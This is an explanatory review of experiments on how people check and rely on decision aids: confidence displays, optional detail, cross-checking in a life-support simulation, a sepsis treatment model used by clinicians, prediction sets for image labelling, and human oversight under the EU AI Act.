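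Changing how the aid expresses its confidence does not seem to solve the problem. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft describe experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which people judged whether an image contained more blue or orange dots. The aid gave a numerical rating of the evidence, a ratio such as 39:1 or a percentage, and none of these formats improved how people used its advice. Price compared several designs, including numbers, bars, pie charts, colours and faces, in a task where people chose a prescription drug plan. The type of display had no effect on trust, and people with no confidence display did as well as the others.

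*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* describes similarly mixed results. In one study, people's trust fell significantly when they learned that a model's input data were highly uncertain. In another, a confidence percentage had little effect on reliance when people also knew the model's overall accuracy.

Price suggests that whether a confidence display helps may depend on the kind of task. Someone comparing many drug plans on many features already has little attention to spare. Learning that the aid's confidence is only 60% gives them a reason to compare the plans again but doesn't make the comparison easier. In the vehicle task, the fuller display made checking easier, but the labels still didn't direct people's checks.

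Results with alarms are more encouraging. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite experiments by Wiczorek and colleagues in which participants performed better with an alarm that had an intermediate level, such as "potentially too high", than with one that showed only "ok" or "too high". Those participants also had a second task, so they could not investigate everything and had more use for a signal that helped them decide where to direct their attention. The students choosing vehicles had only one task and usually finished with time to spare.

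The "somewhat confident" label also appeared on half of all missions, too often to stand out. In every 100 missions, it covered 20 of the 25 wrong recommendations, but people had to check 50 missions to find them. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft suggest testing a rarer label. If it appeared on 20 of every 100 missions and covered 12 of the errors, more than half of the labelled missions would contain an error, but people would have to catch the other 13 errors without a warning.

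## Letting operators choose how deeply to check

With a confidence label, the aid estimates which recommendations need checking. A designer could instead let the operator decide, by showing a simple display and revealing the aid's calculation only on request. Tatasciore and colleagues call this "adaptable transparency". They tested it in the two new vehicle experiments, which they pooled with four older ones.

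People may not closely read a display that always shows everything. Someone who asks for the calculation has presumably decided that it is worth reading, so the researchers hypothesized that this person would study it more carefully than someone who gets it unasked, and would catch more of the aid's mistakes.

Detail available is what the operator could see, detail opened is what the operator brings up on the screen, and detail used is what affects the decision. A designer can make more detail available by adding scores to a display, but an operator may leave the scores closed, or open them and take nothing in. Tatasciore and colleagues hoped that people who chose what to open would use more of it.

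### Asking for the aid's calculation

In both experiments, the aid was right 80% of the time. The simple display showed the weights, and the full display added the scores and their calculation. Each student completed 50 missions with each display and 50 in which they could choose between them. Students could earn a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars for good decisions. People in a pilot study had been reluctant to ask for the full display, so the researchers made sure it appeared immediately and added little clutter.

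In the first experiment, students previewed the weights and hazards for six seconds and then rated the mission's difficulty. In the 50 missions that offered a choice of display, they also picked one. They then saw the recommendation and had 24 seconds to choose a vehicle. A label marked each mission as low or high risk, and a wrong choice on a high-risk mission cost more of the bonus. The second experiment had no preview, risk labels or difficulty ratings. Students started each 30-second mission with the simple display and could click for the full one at any time.

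The lower half of this table compares the missions in which students chose their display with those in which they could not.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 73 | 88 |
| Missions on which they asked for the full display | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never asked | 12 | 21 |
| Students who always asked | 4 | 12 |
| Right advice accepted | More than with the simple display | More than with the simple display |
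| Wrong advice rejected | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Sensitivity (d′) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Time for a correct decision | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Workload | Higher | No significant difference |
| Trust | No significant difference | Higher than with the simple display |

Across the two experiments, students asked for the full display on 41% of missions. Having the choice did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong. In the first experiment, students who could choose accepted 91% of right advice and had a bias of −0.42, which put their results between those for the two fixed displays. They probably accepted more right advice than with the simple display because they were more inclined to agree.

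The higher workload in the first experiment suggests that deciding what to look at takes effort. In the second experiment, trust differed by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and trust was no higher than with a display that always showed the calculation.

The hypothesis also set a demanding standard, because a calculation can help only on missions where the student opens it. Students opened it on 41% of missions, so to beat a display that always showed it, they had to gain about 2.4 times as much each time as people gain on average when it is always shown. They could do this only by opening it on the missions where it would help most or by reading it much more carefully.

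Tatasciore and colleagues could not tell whether students did better on the missions where they asked for more, because those missions were probably harder and some students asked far more often than others. An experimenter could avoid this problem by granting a random half of the requests. Comparing results on granted and refused requests would show how much the calculation helped when people wanted it.

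### Hard missions, but not risky ones

In the first experiment, students who used both displays gave missions an average difficulty rating of 5.5 out of 10 when they went on to ask for the calculation and 3.9 when they did not (p < 0.001). In the second experiment, 63% of the students who had asked at least once said they based the decision on difficulty, for example asking when several hazards lay on the vehicles' paths or the weights were hard to combine. The US Air Force participants who could choose between four and eight options had instead responded to a weakness in the aid.

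Operators can't tell whether the aid is wrong from how hard a mission looks. For example, if one factor carries 80% of the weight and the map shows a single storm, the choice looks easy, and a student may well keep the simple display. If the aid has overlooked that storm, the simple display won't show the error, and the student will find it only by working out the sum from the map. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest showing operators a difficulty rating for each mission, perhaps based on the operators' own past performance. The rating might help them judge when they need support, but it would not tell them when the aid had made a mistake.

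Risk should also have influenced what students opened. Leaving aside the effort of reading it,

value of opening the calculation = gain in the chance of a right choice × cost of a wrong choice

Suppose the calculation raises the chance of a right choice from 90% to 92% on an easy mission and from 70% to 80% on a hard one. If a wrong choice costs 10 cents, opening the calculation is worth 0.2 cents on the easy mission and 1 cent on the hard one. If a wrong choice costs 40 cents, both values are four times as high. A student who wanted the largest bonus should therefore have considered both difficulty and risk when deciding whether to open the calculation.

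Students asked for the calculation on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, not a significant difference (p = 0.10). Tatasciore and colleagues doubt that the students thought the stakes were trivial, because the same kind of bonus had led people to verify more in the earlier experiment by Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues. Students may have looked harder at the map on high-risk missions without asking for the calculation, but if they did, it did not make their choices more accurate.

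Neither experiment varied the deadline, so they cannot show whether people ask for less detail when they are in a hurry. Students left the calculation closed on most missions even though opening it took one click and no waiting, which suggests that the effort of reading it put them off. A real system might also need time to load the data.

### Choosing what to read, or reading it all

*Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020) reports a more favourable result for letting people choose. An early report on this work in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (Madumal, Singh and colleagues, 2018) gives figures for 36 students, who used uncrewed vehicles to watch over sites on land and at sea. An aid proposed two plans, and the student picked the better one or answered that neither was suitable. Separate tabs showed the facts as the aid perceived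 them, its inferences from those facts, and its predictions. In one version students opened whichever tabs they wanted, while in the other they had to go through the information in a fixed order.

Students who could choose responded about 15% faster (p = 0.04) and trusted the aid more (4.04 against 3.66, p = 0.01). They were right in 55% of cases, compared with 51% for the fixed order, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.31). Guessing among three answers would have been right a third of the time, so the task was hard with either version. The early report's usability ratings barely differed between the versions (2.23 against 2.13, p = 0.25), although it describes the one with a choice as much easier to use.

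The comparison was with a sequence that people had to step through, which takes time even if they already know what they want to do. Tatasciore and colleagues instead compared choosing with a full display that appeared all at once, and found that choosing was no faster. Together, the experiments suggest that forcing operators through every step is a mistake, but they do not suggest that choosing makes operators use the information better.

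Tatasciore and colleagues report that people in the later, published study opened the more detailed information on 68% of trials. This was far more often than the students choosing vehicles did, perhaps partly because the task was harder. A person can click on a tab and hardly read it, so requests measure only how often people opened the detail.

### Logging every look at the raw data

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology recorded checking in much finer detail. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule while also doing two smaller tasks. When a valve leaked or a sensor failed, an alarm came on and an aid proposed a diagnosis. Students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each appeared only when they clicked on it, and for only ten seconds. The software logged every click, so the researchers could compare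 the readings students opened with those they needed.

For instance, if the aid diagnoses a fault that would leave the nitrogen flow normal, but the flow is much too low, the diagnosis must be wrong. A student who orders the wrong repair soon finds out, because the alarm stays red.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, analysed the behaviour of 23 students. The researchers had told all of them that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. On average, the students opened 60% of the readings relevant to each diagnosis. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of them followed it. Those who caught the error had opened 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who missed it. The association is strong, but more capable students may have been better both at checking and at interpreting what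 they found.

Thorough checking did not guarantee success, however. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave 42 students one of three aids and had another 14 work without one. Students with an aid opened 93.5% of the readings strictly necessary to verify its diagnoses. This figure is not directly comparable with the 60% in the earlier experiment, which was based on a longer list of all the readings that might be useful. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of the 14 without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

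The aids were still useful overall. Students who had them diagnosed close to 100% of faults correctly when the aid was right, compared with about 91% for those working alone. But on the one fault where the aid was wrong, many students would have done better without it.

Students checked less when checking took more effort. They opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when a fault needed only two, but completed 91.1% of the necessary steps for the most complex faults, which also required them to adjust the system and watch what happened. All three aids gave the same diagnoses, but students with the most automated aid skipped more of the necessary steps for the most complex faults than the other students did. Their aid carried out the whole repair once they confirmed the diagnosis, and they ordered the right repair in about 21 seconds, compared with 28 for students with the other two aids.

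An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues with much the same task had the opposite result, and a built-in wait may explain the difference. Their most automated aid waited for a fixed interval and then acted unless the operator stopped it, so operators gained nothing by agreeing quickly. They spent longer cross-checking than those with a less automated aid. Manzey and colleagues point out that practice also affected those results, so it is unclear how much the wait contributed. A short compulsory delay could still be worth testing where a few seconds do no harm.

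*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that people monitor automation too little when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and beginners do this, and simple practice does not correct it. Experiments with a single task, such as choosing vehicles, may therefore overestimate how much information an operator with several tasks would open.

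### Looking without seeing

In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 18 students followed the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had for earlier faults, apparently because they noticed that something did not fit. Those who missed it spent no longer than usual.

A second experiment, with 88 students, examined what such people had taken in. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped, and the student answered questions about which readings they had opened and what these had shown. The 11 students who accepted it fall into three groups:

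- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen.
- One had opened them all, reported the contradiction correctly and followed the aid anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

Three of the four who misremembered said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it had been much too low. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings.

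Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something they are looking straight at. They cite an eye-tracking study in which pilots looked at their flight-management system's mode indicator and still made an error about the mode. Lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the students' errors. All 88 had passed a 45-minute test of diagnosing faults by hand, according to *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report on the same students by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey.

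The questions came after the decision, so some students may have read the flow correctly and then remembered it in a way that fitted their choice. The unchanged viewing times in the first experiment make inattention more likely, but those times came from different students. The second experiment had only four such cases, which is enough to show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

The distinction also matters for assigning blame. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* separates people who follow an aid without consulting contrary evidence from those who know of such evidence and follow the aid anyway. The article likens the first behaviour to complacency and associates it with negligence. Students who opened every reading but did not take in any of the contradictions do not fit neatly into either category. They had followed the checking procedure, and a supervisor looking only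 at the log would find nothing wrong.

Requiring operators to open certain data before accepting advice would therefore not be enough. The aid could ask the operator to enter the nitrogen flow, or to say whether it is normal, before showing its diagnosis. That would make it harder to click through the readings without reading them, but it would slow down every decision. Gegoff and colleagues similarly asked students whether the aid's information was accurate, but only after the students had chosen a vehicle.

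### What a failure changes

The second Berlin experiment also tested how experience with the aid affects checking. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start. All students then received five or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, which made four groups of 22.

Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. Manzey and colleagues report this difference as significant (p < 0.03), but Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives a p-value of about 0.05. The number of correct diagnoses the aid had given, five or 20, made no significant difference.

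In the two groups with the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others (p < 0.02). This difference lasted throughout the two hours. Their trust fell sharply after the failure, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one. They did not check less as their trust returned, so trust ratings alone would have given a misleading picture of how carefully they were working.

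The type of failure people experience in training matters too. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, half of the students practised with an aid that twice failed to sound an alarm. They later looked at the system more often while it seemed to be running normally, and only 18% overlooked the next missed alarm, compared with 80% of those who had just been told that failures were possible. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the other students. In an earlier experiment, wrong diagnoses during training led people to check diagnoses more but not to watch more closely for missed alarms.

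Training should therefore include examples of each kind of error the aid can make. The 2010 review concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to let an aid's advice replace one's own search for information. The Berlin results suggest that experiencing a failure can reduce errors, although two students who had experienced one still followed the final wrong diagnosis. Instructions had less effect, since the researchers had warned every student to cross-check.

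### Does checking change trust?

The experiments on choosing and checking differ in which of the three quantities they measured.

| Experiment | Detail available | Detail opened | Detail used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between vehicles | Varied by the researchers | Recorded as requests for the full display | Inferred from the choice of vehicle |
| Choosing surveillance plans | Same in both versions, but in a free or fixed order | Recorded as requests for information | Inferred from the choice of plan |
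| Life support, with missed alarms in training | Same for everyone | Logged for every reading | Inferred from the response to a wrong diagnosis |
| Life support, with an early wrong diagnosis | Same for everyone | Logged for every reading | Measured by asking students what they had seen |

None of these studies shows that deeper checking itself changes trust. In the vehicle task, trust rose slightly when students could open the calculation, but each rating covered 50 missions, including those where they left it closed. In the surveillance task, trust was higher among students who could skip information than among those who had to step through all of it. If opening more detail built trust, the second group should have had higher trust, although they may have disliked the fixed order.

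The early failure in the life-support task changed both checking and trust, so the results cannot isolate the effect of one on the other. Students may have regained trust because their checks kept confirming the aid's diagnoses, or because they kept seeing repairs succeed, since the alarm turned green whether or not they had checked.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to check either every diagnosis or only a few, with an aid that makes the same errors for both groups. Everyone would also have to learn the outcome of each decision, because otherwise those who checked more would find out about more of the errors. If trust still differed between the groups, the checking itself would be the likely cause.

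## Treatments and image labels: options scored by machine learning

Students in the life-support experiments could prove a diagnosis wrong by opening the right readings, but operators whose aid relies on machine learning often have no comparable way to prove a recommendation wrong. Operators can redo a weighted sum if they can see its factors and weights. In a learned model, software adjusts the weights, often millions of them, until the model's outputs fit a large set of past examples. An engineer can print these weights, but no single weight represents a recognisable factor such as fuel or distance.

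The scores also mean something different. A neural network that labels photographs gives each label a raw score, then turns the raw scores into percentages with a formula called softmax:

share for a label = e^(its raw score) ÷ sum of e^(raw score) over all labels

If the raw scores are 3 for fox, 1 for wolf and 0 for coyote, the shares are about 84%, 11% and 4%. They add up to 100%, apart from rounding, even if the photograph shows an animal that isn't one of the options, such as a cat. The 84% is a trustworthy probability only if about 84 of every 100 labels with that share are right, and the shares neural networks produce are sometimes too high.

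A person labelling photographs can check the network's label by looking at the photograph, even though they can't redo its calculation. A doctor choosing a treatment has less evidence for checking a recommendation, because the patient receives only one of the possible treatments and nobody sees what the others would have done.

### How a treatment gets its score

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection causes inflammation and organ failure. Besides fighting the infection, doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). They often disagree about how much of each to give, and when. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) gave intensive care clinicians a working decision aid. They built it with the method of the AI Clinician, a well-known model by Komorowski and colleagues, and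 trained it on the records of 18,143 patients.

For each four-hour period, the model sorts the patient into one of 750 groups, called states, using vital signs, laboratory results and other measurements. It can choose among 25 treatments, which combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. A treatment's score estimates how patients in that state eventually fare after receiving it, on a scale from −100 to 100, with higher scores for better survival. In simplified form,

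score of a treatment = sum of (chance of moving to each next state × value of that state)

Suppose 60% of past patients who received fluids moved to a state worth 90 and the other 40% to a state worth 40. Fluids then score 70. If 80% of those who received vasopressors moved to a state worth 80 and the other 20% to a state worth 50, vasopressors score 74 and become the recommendation. The value of each next state is also an estimate and assumes the patient receives the best-scoring treatments from then on.

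A clinician can't redo this calculation without the records of thousands of other patients. Even a correct calculation can produce bad advice. Suppose doctors tended to give vasopressors to patients who looked gravely ill, and the records did not show how ill they looked. More of these patients would have died for reasons unrelated to the drug, and the model would score vasopressors too low.

Researchers also usually test such a model on old records. They can't observe what would have happened to past patients under the model's advice, so they average the patients' actual outcomes, giving more weight to those whose doctors happened to treat them as the model would have. By this measure the model scored 83.8, similar to the original AI Clinician, but nobody had yet tested the AI Clinician prospectively in a hospital.

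### Four displays for 24 clinicians

The participants were 15 attending physicians (the most senior doctors in intensive care), six advanced practice providers and three physicians in specialist training. All worked for one academic hospital system in the eastern United States. Each clinician reviewed four real, anonymised cases over a video call while thinking aloud, and decided whether to increase, reduce or maintain the fluids and the vasopressors.

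They could always see the patient's vital signs, laboratory results, ventilator settings and earlier treatments. The rest of the display changed from one patient to the next:

- no recommendation
- a recommendation in words
- the recommendation with a chart of the five measurements that did most to place the patient in that state
- the recommendation with a bar chart of five treatments ranked by score, coloured by how often clinicians had given each one to similar patients

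The chart of measurements shows why the model put the patient in a particular group, but not why one treatment scored highest for that group. One clinician wondered why a low level of blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, would favour fluids over vasopressors. The chart did not show this, and the clinician went against the aid's recommendation. The bar chart showed the scores of alternatives, but not the medical reasons for them.

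On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the aid 0.83 points more useful with the chart of measurements than with words alone (p = 0.018). They also reported that the aid increased their confidence more with the chart. But they rated cases as 1.08 points harder when they saw the ranked treatments than when they had no aid (p = 0.003). Every clinician saw the displays in the same order, so practice or fatigue may explain some of these differences.

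### Which parts of the advice they followed

Clinicians chose the treatment the aid recommended in about 42% of decisions with each of the three displays that showed a recommendation, so the explanations had no visible effect on agreement. Without the aid, clinicians chose the treatment it would have recommended 33% of the time. Each display was used for 24 decisions, so these rates correspond to about ten matches with the aid and eight without it. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect of the explanations.

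Clinicians with the aid also agreed less often with their senior colleagues, making the same choice as most unaided attending physicians in 50% of decisions, compared with 63% without the aid. Only six of the 36 aided decisions that differed from this majority matched the aid. However, for two of the four patients, the aid and the majority favoured the same treatment, so any decision that differed from the majority also differed from the aid. The low number of matches is therefore not enough to conclude that the aid unsettled clinicians without persuading them.

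Sivaraman and colleagues learned more from what the clinicians said aloud. They sorted them into four groups by how they used the advice.

| Group | Clinicians | Decisions with the aid | Advice had no influence | Clinician switched fully to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Negotiate | 12 | 36 | 18 | 6 |
| Consider | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Trust | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Clinicians switched fully to the aid's advice in only 12 of 72 decisions, although about 30 matched it. They would probably have made many of the matching choices anyway, so the rate of agreement is a poor measure of reliance, as in the US Air Force experiment with eight vehicles.

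The largest group followed some parts of a recommendation but not others. One clinician did not object to the vasopressor but wanted to start with fluids and add the drug within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. Another already agreed with the general plan and was happy to use the aid to set the amount of fluid. These clinicians were more willing to accept unexpected advice when the patient seemed stable. They gave the aid an average usefulness rating of 4.6 out of 7, compared with 2.8 from everyone else.

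The researchers consider this selective use the closest of the four patterns to appropriate reliance. However, the model scores fluids and vasopressors in combination, so a clinician who accepts the fluids and drops the vasopressor has chosen a different one of the 25 treatments. That treatment has its own score, which may not be among the five in the bar chart. A what-if display could show the score before the clinician commits to the treatment.

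The colours on the bar chart also affected decisions. One clinician had planned to give vasopressors but switched to fluids after seeing that very few others had given them. The colours were useful because a rarely used treatment has a less certain score, but they also made common practice look like evidence of good practice. Three clinicians worried that the colours would teach beginners other people's mistakes.

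Seniority did not predict who followed the advice. Both clinicians in the "trust" group were attending physicians, but so were five of the seven who ignored the aid.

### What a clinician can check at the bedside

The clinicians in the study had roughly the same information as the aid. They could check whether the recommendation suited the measurements on screen, but they could not examine the patient. Eleven mentioned that in practice they would next do a bedside test, such as an ultrasound scan or a leg raise. Raising the legs sends blood back towards the heart, so the doctor can see whether more fluid is likely to help before giving any.

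With a leg raise, the clinician can make a what-if comparison on the patient instead of on the model, and get evidence that the aid lacks. One participant called it unfair to expect an algorithm without such data to be as reliable. The clinician can use the test to challenge the advice but not to verify the score, because the test shows how the circulation responds over the next few minutes and the score concerns survival. A patient who responds well to a leg raise might still do better in the long run with an early vasopressor.

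Comparing the recommendation with normal practice exposed one weakness. The researchers had followed the original model in dividing fluid doses into levels with similar numbers of past cases. Since most four-hour periods involved little fluid, the levels were very low. The third was 75 millilitres over four hours, which one doctor compared to "sprinkling water on her". Sepsis guidelines typically recommend starting with about 30 millilitres per kilogram, or 2,100 millilitres for a 70-kilogram patient.

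The same comparison can also lead clinicians to reject good advice. Eight of them expected the aid to follow the guidelines, which recommend fluids first and vasopressors if blood pressure stays low. An aid that only repeated the guidelines would be easy to check but would add little. Some evidence suggests that earlier vasopressors can help. If the model had found patients who would benefit from them, its most valuable advice would have looked wrong to these clinicians.

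Some clinicians therefore wanted evidence from outside the display, such as a randomised trial showing that the aid improves patients' outcomes. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that clinicians won't follow an aid without a convincing trial, but a trial can't show much if its clinicians ignore the advice. Partial acceptance complicates such a trial further, because someone has to decide whether giving fluids now and a vasopressor two hours later counts as following a recommendation to give both at once. The researchers suggest validating particular recommendations for particular kinds of patient, instead of asking clinicians to judge the whole model.

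### A list built to contain the right label

Image labelling has known right answers, so researchers can count how often a display helps. A display can show the model's top label, a fixed number of leading labels, or a prediction set, which is a list built to contain the right label at a stated rate. The list is longer when the model is less certain. The general method for building these sets is called conformal prediction.

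This small example builds sets that should contain the right label at least 80% of the time. It starts with nine photographs that the model has not seen before and whose right labels are known. For each one, the software lists the labels from most to least likely and adds up their percentages until it reaches the right label. Suppose the nine running totals, in order, are:

40, 52, 60, 68, 75, 81, 86, **90**, 97

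The software uses the eighth as its threshold, because 80% of (9 + 1) is 8. For a new photograph, it goes down the model's list and keeps every label whose running total is at most 90.

| Photograph | Model's leading labels | Running totals | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | fox 88%, wolf 7% | 88, 95 | fox |
| Blurred | fox 30%, wolf 25%, coyote 20%, dog 10%, cat 8% | 30, 55, 75, 85, 93 | fox, wolf, coyote, dog |

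The 80% rate holds even if the model's percentages are inaccurate. If the new photograph is the same kind as the other nine, the running total for its right label is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten totals. In eight of those positions it is no higher than the threshold, so the right label is in the set. A poor model still meets the 80% rate, but its lists are longer.

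The 80% rate is an average over many photographs, so the sets could contain the right label for nearly every clear photograph but for a much smaller share of blurred ones. The argument also fails if new photographs differ from those used to set the threshold, and the operator may be unable to tell if they do.

### One label, ten labels or a set

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, recruited 600 people online and gave each of them 16 photographs to label from a list of 1,000 labels. Participants earned 25 cents for each right answer. A quarter had no aid. The others saw the model's top label with its percentage, its top ten labels with percentages, or a prediction set with a stated coverage rate of 95%. The sets listed labels in order of likelihood, without percentages. Anyone who disliked the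 suggestions could search the full list.

Four of each person's photographs were familiar, meaning they came from the same collection as the model's training images. The researchers corrupted the other 12 with blur, snow or frost at the highest severity, to put the model in conditions it had not trained for. They ran the model on all the familiar and corrupted images before choosing some for the experiment.

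| Images | Top label right | Right label in top ten | Right label in set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 82% | 98% | 96% |
| Defocus blur | 52% | 81% | 91% |
| Snow | 51% | 79% | 86% |
| Frost | 43% | 70% | 76% |
| Zoom blur | 38% | 66% | 73% |
| Glass blur | 29% | 55% | 72% |

When images were corrupted, the sets contained the right label less often than the stated 95%. They deteriorated less than the top-ten list because they could grow. For images that were hard for the model, the median set had 15 labels when the images were familiar and between 41 and 63 when they were corrupted. An operator who saw a set of 60 would know that the model was uncertain, but "95%" would still overstate the chance that the set contained the right label.

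The next table shows how often people chose the right label in the experiment.

| Images | Model's top label | People with no aid | One label | Ten labels | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 73% | 53% | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Corrupted | 52% | 38% | 59% | 59% | 63% |

On familiar images, people with an aid did about as well as they would have by always accepting the top label. On corrupted images, where the aid was less reliable, they did 7 to 11 percentage points better than that, with prediction sets slightly ahead. Because the researchers included equal numbers of easy and hard images, the model's accuracy on familiar images was 73%, below its usual 82%. Always accepting the top label would therefore be harder to beat in ordinary use.

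### Long lists help with wrong answers and hurt with right ones

The averages hide opposite effects. Zhang and colleagues counted an image as hard if the model gave the right label less than about a 49% chance. On easy corrupted images, the model's top label was always right, so accuracy was the share of images on which people accepted that label. Accuracy was 90% with one label, 86% with ten and 80% with a set, because a longer list gave people more alternatives to choose over the right label.

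Hard corrupted images came in two groups, with sets averaging 30 labels in one and 91 in the other. In the table, "Shown" means how often the display included the right label.

| Display | Sets of about 30: shown | Sets of about 30: accuracy | Sets of about 91: shown | Sets of about 91: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | – | 24% | – | 52% |
| One label | 0% | 17% | 10% | 41% |
| Ten labels | 60% | 36% | 20% | 30% |
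| Prediction set | 90% | 45% | 90% | 51% |

In the group with sets of about 30, the top label was always wrong. People who saw a set rejected that label and found the right one 45% of the time, compared with 17% for those who saw only the top label. In the other group, accuracy was 22 percentage points lower with ten suggestions than without an aid. The suggestions included the right label for only 20% of the images. With prediction sets, accuracy was about the same as without an aid.

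Showing a set instead of a single label lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points when the top label was right. It raised accuracy by 28 points in the first hard group and 10 in the second. As a rough estimate, if these differences held elsewhere, sets would produce more right answers than single labels only when the model's top label was right less than about 74% of the time, or less than about 50% with images like those in the second group.

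The estimate is uncertain because each group contained only ten photographs. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between people but not between individual photographs, so the results might change with ten different photographs. Differences between the photographs probably explain why people with no aid did much better on the second group than on the first.

More importantly, the experiment did not test what happens when the guarantee fails. The researchers selected images to balance difficulty and set size, and the sets for the corrupted images they chose contained the right label 95% of the time, compared with an average of about 80% over all images with the same corruptions. People might have gained less from sets that left out the right label more often, as they did from top-ten lists. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing this.

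### Staying inside the list

People shown a list of labels tended to choose from it. On familiar images, 95% of those with ten labels and 90% of those with a set took every answer from the display, compared with 39% of those with one label. On corrupted images, the figures were 25%, 48% and 3%, respectively. These figures are lower partly because a person had to choose from the display 12 times, instead of four, to be counted.

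Those who saw one label were also the most likely to report searching the full range of labels for a better match. Similarly, people in the Air Force experiment who saw a single vehicle looked up the others themselves. People who see a list seem to think the search is over, which is a problem if the right answer isn't on it.

The sets for hard corrupted images contained the right label 90% of the time, but people chose it in only about half of cases. The researchers suspect that reading many wrong labels takes too much effort. People may also have done worse with the sets because they lacked percentages, whereas the top-ten list showed when the first label had, say, 80% and the rest almost nothing. No group saw a set with percentages, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

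A designer could require people to choose from the set of labels. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez in which this requirement improved accuracy when the model was well calibrated. But the sets for images distorted by glass blur left out the right label 28% of the time, so people required to choose from them would be wrong at least that often.

Participants did not notice which display helped them most. At the end, they said how much they would pay to use the same display for another 16 images. The average was $1.70 for one label, $1.84 for ten and $1.78 for a set, although the displays had raised earnings by less than a dollar. People with sets earned slightly more than the others but did not value their display more.

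The experiment used a Wide Residual Network, an old design, so the model's accuracy does not indicate how accurate current software is. The effects of list length may still apply to newer models, because even a better model makes some mistakes, and people still have to find the right label among the wrong ones.

### Plans from language-model agents

A language-model agent can write a plan in plain language and then carry it out with other software. The user can read every step, which is an advantage over seeing only a number, such as a treatment score of 74. If the plan is to pay for a hotel before checking that there is a flight, the user can spot the mistake without knowing anything about the model. But if the agent presents only one plan and no scores, the user has to work out what else was possible.

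*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) compared plans that agents wrote automatically with plans that users helped to make. The researchers measured calibrated trust, or trust that fits the quality of the plan. In one task, users who took part in the planning had significantly lower calibrated trust and worse results. The other tasks showed no such harm. Calibrated trust was also quite low in high-risk tasks, where the agent's first plan always had flaws.

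One bad result among several tasks may reflect something particular to that task, but it is still a useful counterexample to the flight-planning experiment, in which pilots who built their own routes examined the forecast more closely. Editing a plan can repair a flaw or introduce one, and if the plan already works, there is no flaw to repair.

### The legal duty to provide oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Following a 2026 amendment, the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the date the requirements start to apply to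 the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The date for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, is 2 August 2028. Article 14 does not specify how much wrong advice the overseers must catch.
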